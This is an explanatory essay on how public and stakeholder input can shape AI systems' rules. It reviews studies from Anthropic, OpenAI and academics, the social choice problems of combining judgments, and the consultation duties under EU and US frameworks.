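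Participants read short conversations between a user and a chatbot, rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them and rated them again. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that five years in the industry meant the engineer no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant objected that such an answer could put someone off higher education altogether. In another, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant called this only partly correct because it left out the worse services that states provide to Black schools.

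The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set that deals with each subject. Some rules count under more than one.

| Subject of the rule | Marginalized groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
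| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility, such as not making assumptions about the user | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The researchers' choice of conversations helps explain the first row. They deliberately picked ambiguous ones, most of them about slights and stereotypes, and left out the most toxic material. Participants who never saw a user ask for help with a weapon had little reason to propose a rule about weapons, though a developer still needs one.

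Bergman and colleagues suggest that marginalized people may especially want a chatbot to be impartial because others often dismiss their experiences. That could be true, but the broad sample of Americans in the Polis exercise also wanted more impartiality than Anthropic's rules contained. Perhaps most people want it and the developers had given it too little attention. To find out whether marginalized people want it more, researchers would have to show the same conversations to people outside those groups.

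The discussions seem to have added most by producing specific rules. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer anyone's race from skin color. A Polis vote might never produce rules like these, because somebody has to think of them first, and voters who have never faced the problem may not see why they matter.

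Participants neither wrote the rules nor had to agree on them. Outside experts checked whether the wording reflected what people had said. A separate review against legal and human rights standards revealed some tensions. Bergman and colleagues concede that expert advice may sometimes have to correct what a community wants. They left how to use the rules in training to later work.

### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

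OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Its Collective Alignment team, which gathers public views on them, grew out of a grant program for experiments with public input, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some of its changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI wanted a varied sample of the public and did not select people based on how a chatbot had affected them.

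Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Instead, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

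The 80 percent figure probably somewhat overstates how well the Spec matches participants' views. As OpenAI points out, the model that applied the rules had already learned from data about human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like, and so agreed with participants for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item from a company that sells access to chatbots, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to narrower audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale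 targeting of individuals. It postponed a popular request to allow erotica for consenting adults because it wanted to do more research first.

OpenAI's reasons for holding back largely concerned people outside the conversation. Participants compared answers to one user's request at a time, and OpenAI observes that they judged erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety. Similarly, tailored propaganda would target voters who take no part in the chat where someone writes it. OpenAI spoke for these bystanders. It may have been right to, but it also has a reputation and a business to protect, and a panel of bystanders would have been a more convincing source for the same conclusion. OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so it can't be sure that it understood what they wanted.

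*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used participants' ratings of criteria to find out why they preferred some responses to others. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for any new response and tested it on 982 people, including 297 new participants from 31 countries. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

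The researchers also made a shorter list that keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on the whole favored both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Under the short list, which includes neither, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage advertising for men only.

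The women who apply to this manager might have strong views about whether a chatbot should object or stay neutral. Some participants had probably been in their position, but the study didn't separate them from the rest. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among the people they asked. They released the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and examining how models behave, and say they do not represent OpenAI's position.

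OpenAI wrote in 2026 that deciding which values AI should embody requires societal deliberation. The people who ranked answers for OpenAI had worked alone, and those who wrote criteria never saw one another's. Neither group had a say in earlier decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list several decisions that collective input could shape before anyone rates a system's answers, including whether to build the system for a given use, which data to collect and what to train it to do. They count the whole public among the stakeholders. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public in technical decisions, because few people are experts in machine learning. This arrangement would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a partisan forum.

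### How far the public and AI's builders disagree

Public input matters less if the people who build AI already share the public's views. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared answers collected in 2025 from 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with answers from 212 members of the public.

| View | AI practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not train on copyrighted work without consent | 64% | 90% |
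| Companies should be able to do so | 31% | 4% |
| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| AI's future effect on society will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |

Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, rather than by random selection. Most were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. People who dislike AI may also have been more willing to respond. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any country's population, although a larger American survey by the Pew Research Center had also found experts more optimistic than the public.

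Neither group was disinterested. Practitioners may earn more if they can use copyrighted work freely, as Loakman and Lin note, while members of the public may fear for their jobs or have written something that a company copied. Practitioners also know more about the technology, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from self-interest. Self-interest can't be the full explanation, since about half of the practitioners expected their own field to harm society.

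An older survey asked about values more directly and had a better sample of the public. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the United States, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values and then considered particular systems, including one a bank used to predict whether loan applicants would repay. On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. But they put fairness first more often than the representative sample did, while that sample gave more weight to safety, privacy and performance.

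This result is a reason to doubt that the public will demand more fairness than a developer's own engineers do. The survey also found that people who said they had suffered discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness first, whereas liberals were more likely to do so than conservatives. An organizer who fills a panel with victims of discrimination therefore can't assume that they will all speak up for fairness, although some may describe unfair treatment that nobody else on the panel has seen.

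## Ways of combining the two kinds of judgment

An organizer who cannot decide whether to trust outsiders or affected people might put both on one panel and average their answers. Whether this helps depends on how each group goes wrong. Its members may differ widely from one another, which statisticians measure as variance, or the whole group may lean away from the right answer, which is bias. If there is a right answer, then for a panel of *n* people:

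expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance ÷ *n*

A larger panel shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first.

### An illustration with $20

The figures in this illustration come from Croson and Konow. After Ann had split the first $10, stakeholders gave her $6.49 of the next $20 on average (standard deviation $2.66), while spectators gave her $9.66 (standard deviation $0.99). The table shows how far a 30-person panel's average would typically be from the fair amount, for three guesses at that amount. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

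| If the fair amount is | 30 stakeholders | 30 spectators | 15 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.66 | $3.21 | $0.18 | $1.63 |
| $8.04 | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0.37 |
| $6.49 | $0.49 | $3.18 | $1.63 |

If $9.66 is the fair amount, spectators are far more accurate than stakeholders. The two groups are equally accurate if the fair amount is about $8.04, and stakeholders are more accurate if it is lower. If $9.66 is fair, asking 3,000 stakeholders instead of 30 would reduce their typical error only from $3.21 to $3.17, because nearly all of that error is bias.

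The data cannot show what amount is fair, and someone who thinks Ben was right to be angry with Ann might put it below the spectators' $9.66. An organizer who doesn't know the fair amount can limit the error by using the mixed panel, which is off by at most about $1.63 if the fair amount is between the two groups' averages.

That condition fails when both groups share a prejudice. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to averaging moral judgments at all. The mean of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the real weight in a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, but the paper argues that morality has no such verifiable answer. Its example is discrimination against Roma people, which most people support in some parts of Europe. Anyone who thinks the majority there is wrong can describe the problem as a bias that outsiders and stakeholders share, which no mixture of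 their judgments would remove.

### When opposite biases cancel

Stakeholders on opposite sides of a dispute may correct each other's biases without a disinterested spectator. Suppose people say how a self-driving car should divide risk, from 0 (protect its passengers) to 100 (protect pedestrians), and the fair answer is 60. If pedestrians answer 75 on average and passengers 45, a panel with equal numbers of each averages 60.

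But with 80 passengers and 20 pedestrians, the average drops to 51. Organization can matter as much as the mix of panelists. If the panel is evenly split but a drivers' association persuades all the passengers to answer 0, the average is 37.5. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would change neither result.

Equal numbers from each side also won't average out to the observers' view if one side leans further from it than the other. In Mayer and colleagues' first crash experiment, with one life at stake on each side, observers were about 10 percentage points below the pedestrians and 30 above the passengers. An even mix of pedestrians and passengers would have averaged about 10 points below the observers. The two sides' motives may be even less alike in a dispute about loans, where a refused applicant may lose a home while another customer saves $5.

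### Five designs and how each can fail

Instead of averaging everyone's answers, an organizer can give people different amounts of power or different jobs.

Weighting votes by stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, can protect a few people with a lot to lose. The invented lending rule saves 10,000 customers $5 each and costs 20 borrowers $2,000 each. With equal votes, the borrowers lose 10,000 to 20. With votes in proportion to dollars, they still lose, 50,000 to 40,000. But if a dollar counts more than 1.25 times as much for them as for the other customers, they win, so the result depends on who sets that number. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle the weights democratically, for example through a council advised by experts, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. Spectators would be natural members of such a council because they gain nothing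 from whichever side gets more weight.

One way to combine the two kinds of judgment is to have affected people identify the harms and outsiders settle the trade-offs. England's health service does something like this when patients report their symptoms and the public's values determine how bad those symptoms are. But outsiders who have heard about a harm may still misjudge how much it matters, as healthy people often do when they imagine a disability. Testimony can also be lost when someone turns it into a question for the outsiders. If applicants say that the bank should not score them at all, and the organizer asks the panel only how much weight addresses should have in the score, the panel never considers the applicants' main objection.

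Affected groups could also have a veto, which would let riverside families block the use of addresses without needing a majority. But nearly every scoring rule hurts somebody, so if every group can veto every change, the bank keeps its present rule, however bad. People who seldom repay could even block the use of repayment records. Bachmann and colleagues mention a milder version for choosing a model's design, the proportional veto core, in which a group can rule out a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. A quarter of the voters could rule out about a quarter of the options, but a group of 1 percent could rule out nothing unless there were more than a hundred options.

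An appeal is weaker than a veto, because it lets an applicant challenge the bank's decision to refuse her while the rule stays in force. This avoids deadlock, but it helps only people who know that a computer scored them and have time to complain. The bank may also correct one score after another without changing the rule.

Stakeholders could also choose rules behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. Gabriel thinks they would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a public service.

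The veil of ignorance removes the motive to favor oneself, but it doesn't supply knowledge. A person who has never been refused a loan may not realize what a refusal can lead to and so may not guard against it. Refused applicants could write the descriptions that the people choosing read, though they would have reason to make their position sound as bad as possible.

### Why the voting rule matters

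Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the field's central difficulty with an example of 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
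| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same 23 people's rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting methods. Under the Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm used, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest majority (A over B), and B wins.

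A more sophisticated rule would not remove the difficulty completely. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that any method for combining rankings of three or more options either always follows one person's ranking or violates at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues applied this theory to the Moral Machine. They used about 14 choices from each of 1.3 million visitors to model how much weight that visitor gave to features such as age or crossing illegally. They then averaged the weights into one model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult every individual model. They intended the system only for cases in which every technical and legal option had failed.

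With two options, the averaged model made the same choice as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2 percent of the time, and with ten options 95.1 percent. The averaged model therefore reproduces the vote well, but this agreement does not show that the vote is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this kind of work treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they believe that much of this noise cancels out. Mistakes that most visitors share do not cancel out, however.

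They also proved that, given the averaged model, almost all common voting rules pick the same winner. The averaging step in their system therefore determines how much influence each group has.

### The tyranny of the majority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found that this averaging step lets a minority prevail in a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about how many people die, and 30 percent care only about whether the pedestrians crossed legally. The averaged model gives deaths a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When the two concerns conflict, the minority prevails only if the difference in legality is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) the difference in deaths, measured on a common scale. By Feffer and colleagues' formula, this happens in about 26 percent of disputes.

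These two groups disagree on half of all cases. If they disagreed on five cases in six, the same minority would win only about 12.5 percent of disputes. Averaging therefore protects a minority least when its views are most unusual.

The majority can do even better by misreporting its views. If its members claim a mild preference for sparing people who cross *illegally*, this cancels the minority's concern for legality, and the averaged model matches the majority's real opinion. They don't need to conspire if each of them knows the groups' sizes and which way the average leans. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever this contest reaches a stable outcome. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that everyone within a group agrees.

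Visitors to a website had little reason to misreport their views, because their answers would not determine how any car behaved. An organized group of stakeholders who knew that their answers would set a real rule would have much more reason to misreport. Spectators' weaker incentive to misreport is an advantage of asking them that the money experiments did not test.

Using the median instead of the average limits exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. However, an honest 3 doesn't move the median either. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group setting, the majority wins every dispute when the median is used, even if everyone is truthful.

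Picking one person at random and following that person's views does give minorities their exact share of influence, since a group of 30 percent has a 30 percent chance of deciding. Nobody gains by lying about their views. Economists have found the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, and few people would want the self-driving cars on their street to follow the views of one randomly chosen stranger.

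### Chatbot ratings as a hidden election

Chatbot developers also run a kind of election when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealized conditions, the standard training method ranks answers as the Borda rule would. This favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

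Suppose ten raters compare three replies to a request for a joke about wheelchair users. Six rank a cruel joke first, a gentle joke second and a refusal last. The other four rank the gentle joke first, the refusal second and the cruel joke last. Under the Borda rule, the gentle joke wins with 14 points to the cruel joke's 12. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. The cruel joke then wins because it beats each of the others by six to four. This seemingly minor data-processing step can therefore determine whether the four raters' strong objection affects the result.

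Conitzer and colleagues would rather have developers openly choose the rule for combining people's judgments. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the same answers and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before training. Jury learning also makes explicit the choice of whose judgments are used.

To decide whose feedback should count, Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect. Since developers can't ask them all, they could draw a representative sample, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their votes to people they trust. An outsider with no stake would have no vote of her own, though a stakeholder might delegate one to her. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced evaluators should count for more. Gabriel doubts that voting methods can settle who has standing, and the proposal supports that doubt, because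 Conitzer and colleagues assume an answer before any voting begins.

### Collective control at each stage

Bachmann and colleagues extend social choice theory from ratings to the whole development of an AI system. They match the decisions made along the way with voting methods that suit them:

| Decision | What people would choose | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow the use | Standards the system must meet, such as a limit on bias | Vote on which measures to use, and take the median of the proposed limits |
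| Training data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Divide the dataset among types of data according to people's preferences |
| Labels | The right label for each example | A voting rule, or labels that record the disagreement |
| Model design | The balance between accuracy, energy use and ease of explanation | Vote among workable designs, or veto some of them |
| Values | The principles in a constitution | An election with several winners, so that different groups get some of theirs |
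| Behavior in use | Sources and principles the system relies on | Principles agreed in advance, since nobody can hold a vote for every answer |

Under this scheme, loan applicants could help set the largest acceptable gap in refusal rates before the bank ordered any software. If the finished system exceeded the limit, the bank could not use it.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to test whether public input makes a difference. One is to compare a system's answers with and without a particular group's stated preferences, since taking part should not leave the group worse off. Another is to check whether the same people keep losing over a long series of decisions, which a test of any single decision would miss. They question the usual requirement that a voting rule treat everyone alike, because an AI system affects some people far more than others and a company could meet that requirement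 by ignoring everyone.

The proposal is a framework that nobody has yet tried on a real system. It doesn't settle who the stakeholders are or how much each should count. In its model of a finished system, the company that controls the system still makes the final decision, so a bank could hold all six votes and ignore the results unless a law or contract made them binding.

### What the law requires

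European law does not make such votes binding, and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment does not even oblige deployers to consult the people affected. Article 27 will require this assessment from lenders that use AI to score applicants, insurers that use AI to assess risks or set prices for life and health cover, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for credit assessment and similar uses by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 27.

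The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, which predates the amendment, requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, who is likely to be affected, what harm they risk, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how to complain. The deployer must then send the results to a supervisory authority. In similar cases it may rely on an assessment by the system's provider, so a bank might comply without anyone having spoken to an applicant.

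Recital 96 of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, suggests involving affected groups only "where appropriate", and a recital creates no duty of its own. It also presents involvement as a way to collect relevant information, not as a right of the people affected. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, went further and called stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments.

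The EU's older data protection law comes closer to requiring consultation. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organization that must assess a risky use of personal data must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but again only where appropriate.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, draws on both detached judges and affected people. It recommends that organizations collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. For risk assessments, it recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not work directly on the system, and consulting users and affected communities as needed. Each organization decides how much consultation its risk tolerance requires.
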